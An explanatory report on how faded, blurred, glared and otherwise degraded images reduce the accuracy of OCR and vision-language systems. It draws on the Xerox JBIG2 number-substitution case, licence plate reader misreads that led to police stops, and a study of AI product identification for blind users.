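# How Faded, Blurred and Glared Images Degrade Vision-Language Systems, and Why Clean Tests Miss It

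## How machines read images and why test scores can mislead

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns images of text into machine-readable characters. Banks use it on cheques, insurers on claim forms, and libraries on old newspapers. For decades it produced only plain text. Newer systems also rebuild tables and formulas, work out the reading order of columns, and answer questions in ordinary sentences about photographs of documents or everyday objects.

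Developers usually score vision-language systems on a clean benchmark, a test set made mostly of sharp, evenly lit, undistorted images. Users submit phone photographs, photocopies of photocopies, and worn receipts. Degradation is any loss of image quality between the original and the picture the system receives. A distribution shift is a difference between the test inputs and the inputs a system receives in use. When there is such a shift, the test score measures performance on images unlike those the system now receives.

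### Three kinds of system

Conventional OCR works in two stages. A detection model locates the lines of text on the page, and a recognition model turns each cropped line into characters. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv5*, call this design the de facto standard in industry. Their version, from the Chinese company Baidu, has about 5 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

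The recognition stage ties each character to a place in the picture. In the next release of the same software, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PP-OCRv6*, the recogniser takes in each line as a strip 48 pixels high and reduces the height until only a single row of features remains, running along the line. It computes how probable each character is at every position in that row, all at once, and a simple rule then merges repeats and drops blanks. Averaging the probabilities over a line gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an office can send the low-scoring lines to a person.

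The weak point is the hand-over from the detector to the recogniser. A line that the detector misses never reaches the recogniser, and the reading of a detected line can change with how tightly it is cropped. Zhang and colleagues cropped the same pieces of text several times, with a looser margin each time, and counted how often the reading stayed the same. It did so for 75.32% of samples with their best model and 54.82% with the larger version of its predecessor. Even with the best model, changing the margin altered the reading of about a quarter of the samples.

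A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text, using an image encoder joined to a language model. *FinixDoc* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on reading financial documents at the Chinese firm Ant Group, describes the usual steps. The encoder turns the page into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of the image, and merges neighbouring tokens to save space. The model joins these tokens to the user's written instruction. The language model then writes the output piece by piece, basing each piece on the image and everything it has already written.

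That last dependence separates a VLM from the strip reader. A language model has a language prior, an expectation of which words are likely regardless of what the image shows. On a sharp page the prior mostly agrees with the image and does no harm. On a poor one it can supply fluent text that isn't on the page, and Zhang and colleagues found more invented text in four VLMs than in their own recogniser. The difference is one of degree, though, because the recogniser probably keeps some knowledge of likely spellings too. They train it with a second decoder that works as an implicit language model, and although they remove that decoder before use, some of what it learned probably remains in the parts the two decoders shared.

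General-purpose VLMs such as Gemini, GPT or Claude handle documents as one task among many, while specialist parsers are trained mainly to turn document pages into structured text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a comparison of 58 systems, divides the specialists by design: some analyse the layout first and then recognise each region, while others convert the page image directly into marked-up text. Many specialists are small VLMs, so they have a language prior too. A model's size is a poor guide to its score. In that comparison, MinerU2.5-Pro, a specialist with 1.2 billion parameters, averaged 70.07 out of 100, and Kimi K2.6, a general model with a trillion, averaged 70.10.

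Any of these systems may also lose detail before it starts reading. An encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, so software shrinks very large pages to fit, and small print loses pixels. Wang and colleagues report this for pages of more than 100 million pixels. Conventional detectors also perform worse on small text. When Zhang and colleagues reduced 600 test images to about a third of their width and height, their best detector's score fell from 89.7 to 76.3.

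### What damage does to a letter

In ten-point type scanned at 300 dots per inch, a line of text is about 42 pixels tall and the main strokes of a letter are three or four pixels wide. One thin bar distinguishes an *e* from a *c*. The kinds of image damage described below affect details of this size.

Fading lowers the contrast between ink and paper. Thin strokes disappear first, so an *e* loses its bar before its outer curve. Programs that convert a page to pure black and white before reading it make this loss abrupt, because every stroke paler than the cut-off becomes white.

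Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so the gaps in and between characters fill with grey. A *c* starts to look like an *o*, *rn* like an *m*, and a 6 like an 8. Urbanski and Peters (2025), in *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, blurred images of university entrance exam questions in seven steps, with a radius of one to seven pixels at 300 dots per inch. They write that at seven pixels the text is practically illegible to the human eye, which makes sense because a blur of that radius reaches well past the width of a stroke. They also darkened pages and added random speckle to imitate a camera that amplifies a weak signal in poor light.

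Glare occurs when a reflection drives the camera sensor to its maximum, turning every pixel in the patch white. Software can strengthen the faint trace left by a faded stroke, but glare leaves no trace of the strokes it covers. Glare is also local, so it can remove one digit from a number and leave the others crisp.

Skew, which here includes tilt and perspective, moves strokes without erasing them. In a photograph taken at a low angle, the letters lean and the far lines get fewer pixels than the near ones, and a detector designed for level text may cut through a line or join two. A page that curves into the spine of a book causes the same problems near the spine. Finally, compression saves space by discarding fine detail. The common JPEG format does this in blocks of eight by eight pixels. Because the edges of letters are fine detail, strong compression leaves ripples around them and can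 smear the small openings in a 3 or a 5. Social media apps often compress a screenshot again each time someone shares it.

Damage is legible when a careful person can still read the text, and illegible when the information is gone. If the text is legible, the system should transcribe it, and any mistake is the system's fault. If it is illegible, the system should mark the passage as unreadable, because even a correct answer would be a guess. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish a "Low-Quality Zone" from an "Ambiguous-Unrecoverable Zone". For the second they adopt the rule "better omission than error", but they leave the refusal mechanism to future work. A single page, or even a single number, often has both legible and illegible parts. The boundary is also not perfectly sharp, because people's expectations affect what they can read. A pharmacist who knows the drug, for example, can read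 a scrawl that no one else can.

### Scoring a transcription

The standard scores count edits. Software lines up the output with the true text and finds the smallest number of changes that separates them: substitutions (S), where a wrong character stands for the right one, deletions (D), where a character is missing, and insertions (I), where the output has an extra one. The character error rate (CER) divides that total by the number of characters in the true text, N:

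CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is the same fraction counted in words. Normalised edit distance is the number of character edits divided by the length of the correct text or the output, whichever is longer, so it stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose an invented label reads "Take 15 mg daily", which has four words and 16 characters, counting spaces. If a system returns "Take 150 mg daily", the one inserted character gives a CER of 1/16, or 6.25%, and the one wrong word in four gives a WER of 25%. The output is 17 characters long, so the normalised edit distance is 1/17, about 5.9%. The table adds two more possible misreadings of the same label.

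| Output | CER | WER | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 150 mg daily | 6.25% | 25% | 5.9% |
| Take 15 mg dail | 6.25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Take 15 mg | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |

CER and WER can exceed 100%, because when a system adds whole sentences, its output can need more edits than the true text has characters. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports accuracy as one minus CER and notes that this figure can be negative. Urbanski and Peters found that a small open VLM from 2024 had an average WER above 100% at the strongest blur and at the steepest perspective. WER is also less reliable for scripts that put no spaces between words, because software must first split the text into words, and its mistakes affect the score.

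Papers also use the same metric name for different formulas, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing their figures. *GutenOCR* (2026) divides by the length of the longer string and still calls the result CER. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints a formula for "normalized edit distance" that is one minus the usual fraction, so a high value would be good.

### The same score, different harm

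Suppose the correct text is "Take 15 mg daily." If a system reads it as "Take 15 mg dail", a nurse supplies the missing letter without thinking. "Take 15 mg" omits how often to take it, and somebody may ask. "Take 150 mg daily" looks like a complete, ordinary instruction, but the dose is ten times too high. The character error rate (CER) is the same for the wrong dose as for the missing letter, and six times as high for the missing word. The word error rate (WER) is the same for all three.

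This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that gives neither the user nor later software any sign of an error. Errors in digits are especially likely to go unnoticed. A dictionary check can catch a misspelled word, but almost any string of digits is a possible amount, and the surrounding sentence seldom shows which amount is right.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows real cases of models misreading numbers. On a clean image of a bill of lading, the document that accompanies a shipment, the specialist parser GLM-OCR turned a total of USD 426,370.00 into USD 420,370.00, a 6,000-dollar error from one wrong digit. The parser correctly transcribed the same amount written in words elsewhere on the page, so a program that compared the two would have caught the error, but not one that collected only the figure. Gemini-3.1-Pro changed a revenue growth of +11% to 112% on an unevenly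 lit picture of a page, though it had read the clean version correctly.

Omissions are easier to notice only when the remaining text looks incomplete. MinerU2.5-Pro dropped "Hazelnut" from "Jerusalem Artichoke / Hazelnut / Truffle" when reading a photograph of a creased menu taken at an angle. The remaining text looks like a normal menu line, so a diner with a nut allergy would have no reason to question it.

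Edit counts reflect none of this because they weight every error equally, and *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) finds that they are the only results reported for many systems. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) proposes a score that keeps the form of CER but replaces the weight of one per edit with a severity between zero, for a change of surface only, and one, for content that is lost beyond recovery. The score equals CER if every edit has a severity of one and is lower otherwise. On the invented label, the extra zero should still add the full 6.25%, while the missing *y* should add almost nothing. The drawback is that a judge, which can also be wrong, has to decide how severe each edit is.

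### How the mix of images sets the accuracy

Even a perfect measure of error would leave a second problem, which is plain arithmetic. Accuracy in use is a weighted average. Sort the incoming images by quality, multiply the share of each level by the accuracy at that level, and add up:

accuracy in use = Σ (share of level × accuracy at level)

Suppose a system reads 98% of clean images correctly, 90% of mildly damaged ones and 60% of badly damaged ones. If 70% of the images it receives in use are clean, 20% are mildly damaged and 10% are badly damaged, its overall accuracy is 68.6 + 18 + 6 = 92.6%. If those shares change to 50%, 30% and 20%, the same model's accuracy falls to 49 + 27 + 12 = 88%.

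The change is easier to see in errors than in accuracies. Per thousand images, the system gets 74 wrong under the first mix and 120 under the second, while its owner would have expected 20 from a test on clean images alone. Badly damaged images account for 40 of the 74 errors and 80 of the 120, so a small share of such images can cause most of the errors. An insurer can shift from the first mix to the second simply by letting customers photograph their claim forms instead of posting them.

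The formula requires both the share of images at each quality level and the system's accuracy at that level. A clean benchmark gives only the accuracy at the top level. The levels are also rough, because "badly damaged" may mean creases one month and glare the next, and the system may not be 60% accurate on both.

### What the clean benchmarks contain

OmniDocBench is probably the test that developers of document parsers cite most. Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024) began with more than 200,000 PDF files from a public web crawl, search engines and internal collections. They grouped pages by appearance, sampled 6,000 that looked different from one another, and balanced these down to 981 pages of nine types, including academic papers, slides, exam papers, newspapers and handwritten notes. The variety in the collection is in kinds of document. They marked 28 pages as fuzzy scans and 65 as watermarked.

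The 28 fuzzy scans make up 2.9% of the 981 pages, so under the formula a system could return nothing for all of them and lose less than three points overall. The fuzzy pages were also scored separately, and the results varied widely between systems. MinerU, a chain of separate tools, did much worse on them, with a normalised edit distance of 0.150 against 0.079 on pages with no special problem. The general VLM Qwen2-VL-72B did about equally well on both, at 0.082 and 0.084. Both systems date from 2024. The two groups contain different pages, so blur may not explain all of MinerU's gap.

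Later versions are larger. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages, and version 1.6 adds 296 hard ones, but these are hard because of their nested tables, dense formulas and unusual layouts. Another widely used test, olmOCR-Bench, also uses PDF pages but is scored differently. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as 1,400 pages with over 7,000 small checks that a system either passes or fails. Wang and colleagues observe that leading models now differ little on such clear, regular pages, and that models that score well on them still fail in Ant Group's daily work.

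Clean pages dominate mainly because they are easier to collect and label. Web crawls return PDF files in bulk, most of them made on a computer and never printed. The exact text is often available from the source file, which let the older dataset DocBank label 500,000 pages from their LaTeX sources. A photographed receipt has no source file, so one person has to type out the text and another has to check it. Where the print is illegible, they may never agree on a true text to score against. Privacy is a further obstacle, because the worst images tend to be medical receipts, identity cards and claim papers. Ant Group released only the part of its test set that had passed a compliance review.

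Researchers get around the labelling problem by printing pages whose text they already know and photographing them. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, 58 systems lost 11.61 points on average when photographs and recompressed screenshots replaced the clean originals. Even these tests contain few images that are close to illegible. *Real5-OmniDocBench* keeps ordinary softness and noise, but its makers retook any picture too blurred to read.

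## Copiers and licence plate readers that returned wrong characters

Xerox office machines changed digits in scanned images before any software tried to read them. Police licence plate readers run OCR on photographs of passing cars, often at night, and some of their misreads have led to armed stops. People discovered both problems when the machines were already in everyday use.

### Digits that changed inside a scanner

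In July 2013, the German technology researcher David Kriesel found wrong numbers in the printout of a construction plan he had scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre, as he describes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The plan gave the floor area of each room in a small box. In the printout, a room of about 22 square metres was next to a much larger room labelled 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one number changed from 21.11 to 14.13. The wrong numbers were sharp and neatly set, so only someone who compared them with the sizes of the rooms would notice.

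Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the machine was only supposed to save a picture of the page. The fault lay in how it compressed that picture. It stored scans in JBIG2, an image format designed for pages of text. The software cuts the page into small patches, roughly one for each character, and groups the patches that look alike. For each group, it stores one patch and the positions of the others. When someone opens the file, the viewer pastes the stored patch into all of those positions. A page with 400 copies of the letter *e* needs only one picture of an *e*.

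The risk of a wrong character depends on how alike two patches must be to share a group. In seven-point type scanned at 200 dots per inch, a digit is about 14 pixels tall, and a 6 differs from an 8 mainly by one short stroke at the upper right. If the matching rule tolerates a difference of a few pixels, a 6 can be placed in a group whose stored patch is an 8. The file then shows a crisp 8, copied from elsewhere on the page, in place of the 6.

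JBIG2 also has a lossless mode that prevents this by storing the difference between each original patch and its replacement, so the viewer can restore the original exactly. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's code, but he concluded that the machines skipped this correction.

Kriesel found the same fault in a table of costs, where a 65 had become an 85 and a 60 had become an 80. Someone noticed the errors because the costs should have risen down the column. That scan was already several weeks old. Kriesel then printed a page of numbers in seven-point Arial and scanned it. Many sixes became eights, while the sixes around them stayed correct.

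An OCR engine or VLM that received the altered cost table would read 85, which is what the image shows. Its confidence score would probably be high because the digit is sharp. Its character error rate would be zero if calculated against the scan, and the error would appear only in a comparison with the paper original.

### The dispute over factory settings

Kriesel told Xerox about the fault on 25 July. The support staff he dealt with had never heard of it, although some reproduced it on their own machines. He published his findings about a week later. Readers then reported the fault on six more models. Kriesel passed these reports on as plausible hearsay in *Other Xerox devices reportedly affected*. Xerox later listed more than a dozen affected product families.

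The machines offered three levels of compression. "Normal" gave the smallest files, and the factory default was the middle level, "higher". On 6 August a reader found a notice about character substitution in his machine's settings menu, and the manuals mentioned it too. The same day a Xerox vice president, Rick Dastin, told Kriesel that the company knew substitutions could occur and that this was intended. Kriesel objected that few people would expect a setting called "normal" to change numbers.

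Xerox then told customers who kept the factory settings, "You will not see a character substitution issue." Two days later Kriesel produced substitutions with compression set to "higher" and the resolution at 300 dots per inch, above the recommended minimum of 200. He waited for Xerox to confirm the result before publishing it. On 12 August, by his account, the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could alter numbers at all three compression levels.

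Xerox (2013) was more cautious in a Q&A dated 13 August, saying that substitution was "unlikely" in normal office documents with the default settings. The company associated the problem with "stress documents", which have some combination of small type, poor legibility, stray pixels and repeated scanning. It added that the fault affected only scanning to digital files, not copying, printing or ordinary faxing.

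This explanation is partly plausible. Stray pixels and repeated scans make characters harder to tell apart, so a loose matching rule should make more mistakes on a worn page. But Kriesel found substitutions in small characters that were perfectly readable on paper. His test at the recommended settings, which Xerox confirmed, is also evidence against the idea that customers caused the problem by changing those settings.

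Xerox released the first patches on 22 August. Kriesel had tested one beforehand and found that it removed pattern matching completely. According to reseller data he cites, hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use. Xerox sold them through many separate dealers and had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines received the patch. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving. Kriesel does not blame the format itself, since its lossless mode would have kept every digit.

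### How often plate alerts are wrong

A licence plate reader photographs a passing car, reads the plate with OCR, and sends an alert if the result matches a hot list of plates that the police want. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles that its Flock Safety cameras sent in 2023 and 2024. The system had misread the plate in 1,011 cases, or 71%, and read it correctly in the other 416, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*.

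Cameras that read most plates correctly could still send mostly false alerts, because very few passing cars are wanted. The 71% figure therefore does not mean that the cameras misread 71% of all plates. Flock claims to capture 93 plates in 100 accurately, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a list of cases from a legal group that represents residents suing two cities over such cameras.

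If 100,000 cars pass a plate reader that is 93% accurate, it misreads about 7,000 plates. Most misreadings match nothing on the hot list, but if one in 300 matches a wanted plate, they cause about 23 false alerts. If ten of the cars are on the list, they cause about nine true alerts, so about 72% of all alerts are false. The one in 300 is an invented figure, but in any realistic version of this calculation, unwanted cars far outnumber wanted ones.

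The audit of alerts also leaves out wanted cars that the system missed. Techdirt describes at least two cases in which suspects drove through Roseville's network and the cameras took no usable picture of the plate.

The Roseville police do not name glare, blur, dirt or darkness as a cause of the misreads. Flock pointed to older hardware and to cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than it recommends. Distance would leave fewer pixels for each character, which fits reported errors such as a 2 read as a 3 and an N read as a V. But Flock's explanation does not show how many of the 1,011 errors came from distance. Flock also said performance had improved significantly, but the police disputed this. Carscoops (2026) reports that the police still use the system because it helps them solve crimes.

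Menlo Park, also in California, had a similar problem with false alerts before Roseville did. A police staff report there classed the "vast majority" of 141 hits as false reads, TheBlaze (2014) reported. A police spokeswoman gave the example of an 8 read as a B but did not say what made the plates hard to read.

### Stops that followed a misread

At about 11:15 on the night of 30 March 2009, a licence plate reader on a San Francisco police car photographed a burgundy Lexus driven by Denise Green. It misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which belonged to a wanted grey GMC truck. Judge William Sessions writes in the appeal court's opinion, *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), that darkness had made the photograph blurry and illegible.

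The officer in the camera car, Alberto Esparza, could not read the photograph and had no clear view of the plate. He had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number for others to act on. Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus nearby and noticed that the start of its plate matched. He called for backup and stopped the car. At least four officers drew their weapons, and Kim handcuffed Green while she knelt. Kim checked the full plate only after the officers had searched her and the car.

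Sessions blames the darkness for the illegible photograph and does not separately explain the plate reader's error, but the reader worked from that same photograph. It returned seven characters, six of them correct, and Kim heard nothing over the radio to suggest that one might be unreliable.

The table compares this case with five from the Institute for Justice.

| Place and date | Misread | Cause on record | What the police did |
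|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, March 2009 | 3 as 7 | Darkness, which left the photograph illegible | Handcuffed the driver at gunpoint |
| Atherton, California, April 2021 | Not given | Dirt covering part of the plate | Held the driver at gunpoint |
| York County, South Carolina, February 2024 | One character | Tinted plate cover, according to the sheriff's office | Held the driver at gunpoint |
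| Toledo, Ohio, April 2024 | 7 as 2 | None given | Set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours |
| Morristown, Tennessee, June 2024 | O as 0 | None given | Held two grandparents at gunpoint |
| Sherwood, Arkansas, February 2026 | One digit | None given | Held a couple at gunpoint |

The Toledo driver later received a $35,000 settlement, according to da Costa in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. Nobody recorded glare as the cause in any of the six cases. The cause is unknown in three of them, and the Morristown error may have happened even with a sharp image, because an O and a 0 look almost the same. The Institute for Justice gathered its cases from media reports and court records. Its list shows that such stops happen, but not how often, and the group has a reason to look for bad outcomes because it is involved in lawsuits against the cameras.

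The same group attributes only about a third of its cases to machine error. In most of the others, officers entered the wrong information or misinterpreted what the system returned. In Los Angeles, the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) counts 161 alerts in two months of 2025 where officers confirmed that the plate matched but then found that the car was not stolen. A better camera would not have prevented these alerts. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the police department mostly blamed late updates to the hot lists.

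News reports can obscure this difference. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* begins with Brian Hofer, whom officers held at gunpoint with his brother in 2018, but the Institute for Justice attributes that stop to police leaving a recovered rental car on the hot list.

The matching rule can cause false alerts too. In 2026 police in Minnesota stopped a motoring journalist in a Range Rover after Flock's system matched its plate, 34 10 DTM, to a hot-list entry for 34 DTM. According to an explanation reproduced in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), the system would have sent the alert even if the 10 had been as large as the other characters. Police often have only part of a plate to search for, so they ask for alerts on partial matches and are supposed to compare the full plate themselves.

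### Reading plates in poor light

The stops show little about how much darkness reduces accuracy. *BLPR* (Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues, 2026) measured this for licence plates in La Paz, Bolivia. In its first 3,541 street images, it labelled 3,241 plates as skewed, 1,067 as blurred and 760 as poorly lit, and many had more than one problem. For a later test set of 503 images, it also recorded the light level, distance and camera angle.

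They scored characters by precision (the share of returned characters that are correct) and recall (the share of true characters that are returned). The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1. Their main recogniser scored 0.990 on the controlled images and 0.801 on the street images. The two sets contain different photographs, and the recogniser had trained on images from the controlled set, so poor image quality does not explain the whole gap.

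On the street set, the recogniser alone scored 0.911 in medium light and 0.529 in low light. In low light its precision was still 88%, but its recall was only 38%, so its errors were mostly missing characters. These omissions are fairly easy to detect, because a Bolivian plate has six or seven characters and a result with three is obviously incomplete.

The system uses this sign to decide when it needs help. It sends a plate to Gemma3, a small general-purpose VLM with about 4 billion parameters, if the recogniser finds fewer than six characters or if one character has much lower confidence than another:

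lowest character confidence / highest character confidence < 0.15

With this fallback, the F1 score in low light rose from 0.529 to 0.892. Correcting the image's brightness and angle without the VLM left the score at 0.529. The VLM alone scored slightly higher in low light, at 0.895, but took about 1.2 seconds per plate. The combined system averaged 0.4 seconds across all conditions because it sent only 34.9% of plates to the VLM (76% in low light). The paper gives the threshold as 0.15, but the 34.9% matches its separate trial of a 0.20 threshold.

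The fallback increases the number of wrong characters, which the F1 score does not show separately. Based on the reported precision and recall, the recogniser alone returned about 38 correct and 5 wrong characters for every 100 on poorly lit plates. With the fallback, the system returned about 88 correct and 9 wrong. The VLM recovers most of the text but also adds some silent failures, because a full-length plate with one wrong character looks complete.

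Matching a plate against a hot list also requires every character to be correct. If 88% of characters are correct and errors are spread at random, fewer than half of six-character plates will be read without error. Real errors probably cluster on the worst images, so the true share of fully correct plates should be higher, but the paper does not report it.

The choice of VLM also matters. When Auza Banegas and colleagues tested each model alone, Llama 3.2 Vision found slightly more of the true characters than Gemma3, but only 17% of the characters it returned were correct. The researchers left out plates that the detector had missed and those that were far away, so the results cover fairly easy distances. They also warn that the system may fail on severe motion blur.

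### What could have caught the errors

The most reliable way to check a Xerox scan was to compare it with the paper original, which an office can't do if it scans its files so it can discard the paper. Kriesel argues that nobody can then prove which characters were originally in the places where the software reused a patch. Some errors conflict with nearby numbers, as those in the room areas and rising costs did, but a wrong number in an unsorted list might never look odd.

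Scanning a page twice would have exposed the errors on the WorkCentre 7556, which made different ones on each run, but not on the WorkCentre 7535, the other model Kriesel tested. The 7535 repeated the same errors every time, so matching scans would have made the wrong numbers look more trustworthy.

A licence plate stays on the car, so an officer close enough can usually compare it with the alert. Roseville requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the hot-list entry, and an officer must then confirm the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher. The department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or arrest. The checks take work because staff have to reject about five of every seven alerts.

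San Francisco told its officers to confirm the plate by eye and to confirm that the number was wanted. In Green's case they only confirmed that the number was wanted, which could not catch the misread because the reader had sent the alert after finding 5SOW750 on the list. Dispatch reported that the number belonged to a grey GMC truck, and Kim knew that he was following a dark Lexus. He also stopped behind Green at a red light with a clear view of the plate, and later admitted that reading all of it would have removed his grounds for the stop.

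The city argued that Kim could assume Esparza had checked the plate, although Esparza had never said he had. San Francisco had no policy that made either officer responsible for checking it. The appeal court held that a jury could find Kim's assumption unreasonable and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding who was liable.

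## Product photographs taken by blind people

A blind person who photographs a tin to find out what is in it cannot check the answer by looking, and cannot see whether the photograph is blurred or has cut off half the label. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked blind and low-vision people about the errors they encounter when they use AI to identify products. They then measured how often four VLMs named products correctly from good and bad photographs.

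### What users ask and how rarely they check

The survey ran in March 2025 and drew 86 usable responses from adults in the United States. All respondents used a screen reader and at least one AI captioning tool regularly, so the sample leaves out people who had tried the tools and given up. More than 80% had a university degree.

About three-quarters of respondents used AI to identify products at least once a week. The most common tool was Be My AI (66 people), the automated service of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind users with sighted volunteers. It was followed by Microsoft's Seeing AI (60), the captioning built into screen readers (44), ChatGPT (33), the accessibility tool Access AI (26) and Ray-Ban Meta glasses (25). Half the respondents also used a remote sighted helper at least weekly.

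Their choice between software and people depended on the task. Of the 86, 59 would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label. For a medicine label, 39 would, even though several of the tools carry warnings against this use. Yet when asked which source they preferred if safety mattered most, 46 leaned towards a human. Privacy may explain part of the difference, because 48 preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most, and some said they would be embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a stranger.

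More than half of the respondents checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. Respondents rated how often captions contained each type of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Leaving out critical information was the most frequent, with an average of 3.82. Partly correct captions averaged 3.32 and completely invented ones 2.66. One respondent wanted the colour name of a lipstick but heard everything on the packaging except that. Another couldn't find out whether a packet held pork chops or neck bones.

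Some of the wrong captions were absurd. Tools identified one respondent's green beans as spark plugs and another's boots as food. Anyone holding the object would probably reject those captions. Near misses are more dangerous because people can't detect them by touch. Frozen shrimp was identified as frozen chicken, and canned pears as canned peaches in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. One person had heard medicine names completely different from those on the packet. Another became suspicious only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and then phoned the pharmacy.

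People can report only the errors they eventually notice, so these ratings probably understate the number of silent failures. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants used a prototype to recognise common foods and caught only about half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts. The survey also can't show how many errors came from poor photographs, because nobody kept the pictures.

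### Where the test photographs came from

For the experiment, Garg and colleagues used pictures from VizWiz, a phone app released in May 2011. A blind user took a photograph, recorded a spoken question about it and got an answer from a person online. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions over four years. They turned part of this collection into a public dataset. Most image datasets of the time came from the web, where somebody had already judged each picture good enough to upload, a judgement that blind users could not make about their own photographs.

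Users had agreed to share 48,169 of the questions. Gurari and colleagues removed 14,796 of them, about half because the question was missing and the rest mainly to protect privacy. They removed prescriptions, bank statements and addressed letters, as well as 578 poor images in which later enhancement might have revealed something private. The public set therefore lacks many of the documents that users most need to read correctly. Its photographs were also taken on phones more than a decade ago.

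Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, added quality labels to 39,181 VizWiz images. For each image, five crowdworkers either described it in a sentence or marked its content as unrecognisable, then ticked any faults they saw. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it.

By that rule, 55.6% of the images were poorly framed (part of a necessary object was outside the picture), 41.0% were blurred and 17.5% were rotated. Only 5.6% were too dark, 5.3% too bright and 3.6% obstructed, for example by a finger over the lens. The three rarest faults did the most harm. Just over 40% of the images with each fault were unrecognisable, compared with 8.3% of rotated images and 14.8% of the whole collection.

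The labels are partly subjective. Nearly half the images also counted as having no flaws, and this group overlaps with the 55.6% because two workers could mark a flaw that two others did not see. Garg and colleagues dealt with this by requiring four or five workers to agree.

### Four models and 1,859 products

The study started with 23,431 VizWiz images and kept the 14,398 that contained text and that at least three of the five workers had been able to describe. It then selected a high-quality group, in which four or five workers saw no fault, and a low-quality group, in which four or five agreed on at least one fault. Four researchers checked every image in these groups by hand and kept those showing a single packaged product.

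The team recorded each product's type, brand and variety, for instance "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked each record. The team dropped photographs of products it could not identify. The final set had 729 high-quality and 1,130 low-quality images.

Two of the four models, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were commercial. GPT-4.1 was chosen because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all relied on OpenAI models of that generation. The other two, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, have public weights, so people who don't want to send private pictures to a company can run them on their own equipment.

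Each model wrote one caption per photograph, and the researchers judged all 7,436 captions themselves without knowing which model wrote each one. Automatic scores compare a caption's wording with a reference, so a caption that said "Coke Zero" instead of "Diet Coke" could still score well. The researchers counted a caption as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety and contained no serious error. The four judges agreed closely on a trial batch of 200 captions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

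The table gives the percentage of products that each model identified correctly.

| Faults in the photograph | Images | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| One or more | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Exactly one | 460 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 48.3 |
| Two or more | 670 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
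| Framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

GPT-4.1 made about 15 errors per thousand good photographs and about 250 per thousand bad ones. On bad photographs it kept 76% of the accuracy it had on good ones, while Gemini kept 75%, Llama 51% and Molmo 42%. GPT-4.1 led Molmo by 12 percentage points on good photographs and by 39 on bad ones, so anyone comparing the two only on good photographs would greatly underestimate the gap on bad ones.

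Of the low-quality photographs, 59% had more than one fault. GPT-4.1 identified 78.3% of products when blur was the only fault and 57.3% when the picture was also rotated, though the second figure is based on only 75 images. It identified 63.6% when the pictures were blurred, rotated and poorly framed. Poor framing is unlikely to have helped. The difference is small enough to be chance, or the products in that group may have been easier to recognise.

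The wrong captions often contained as much detail as the right ones, and nothing in the following examples would tell a listener that the model was guessing. Only GPT-4.1 identified a blurred can of light red kidney beans. Gemini described it as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, including the colours of the lettering, while Llama called it tomato soup and Molmo called it turkey chili. GPT-4.1 identified a carton of Sprite Zero, with the brand name partly out of view, as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero.

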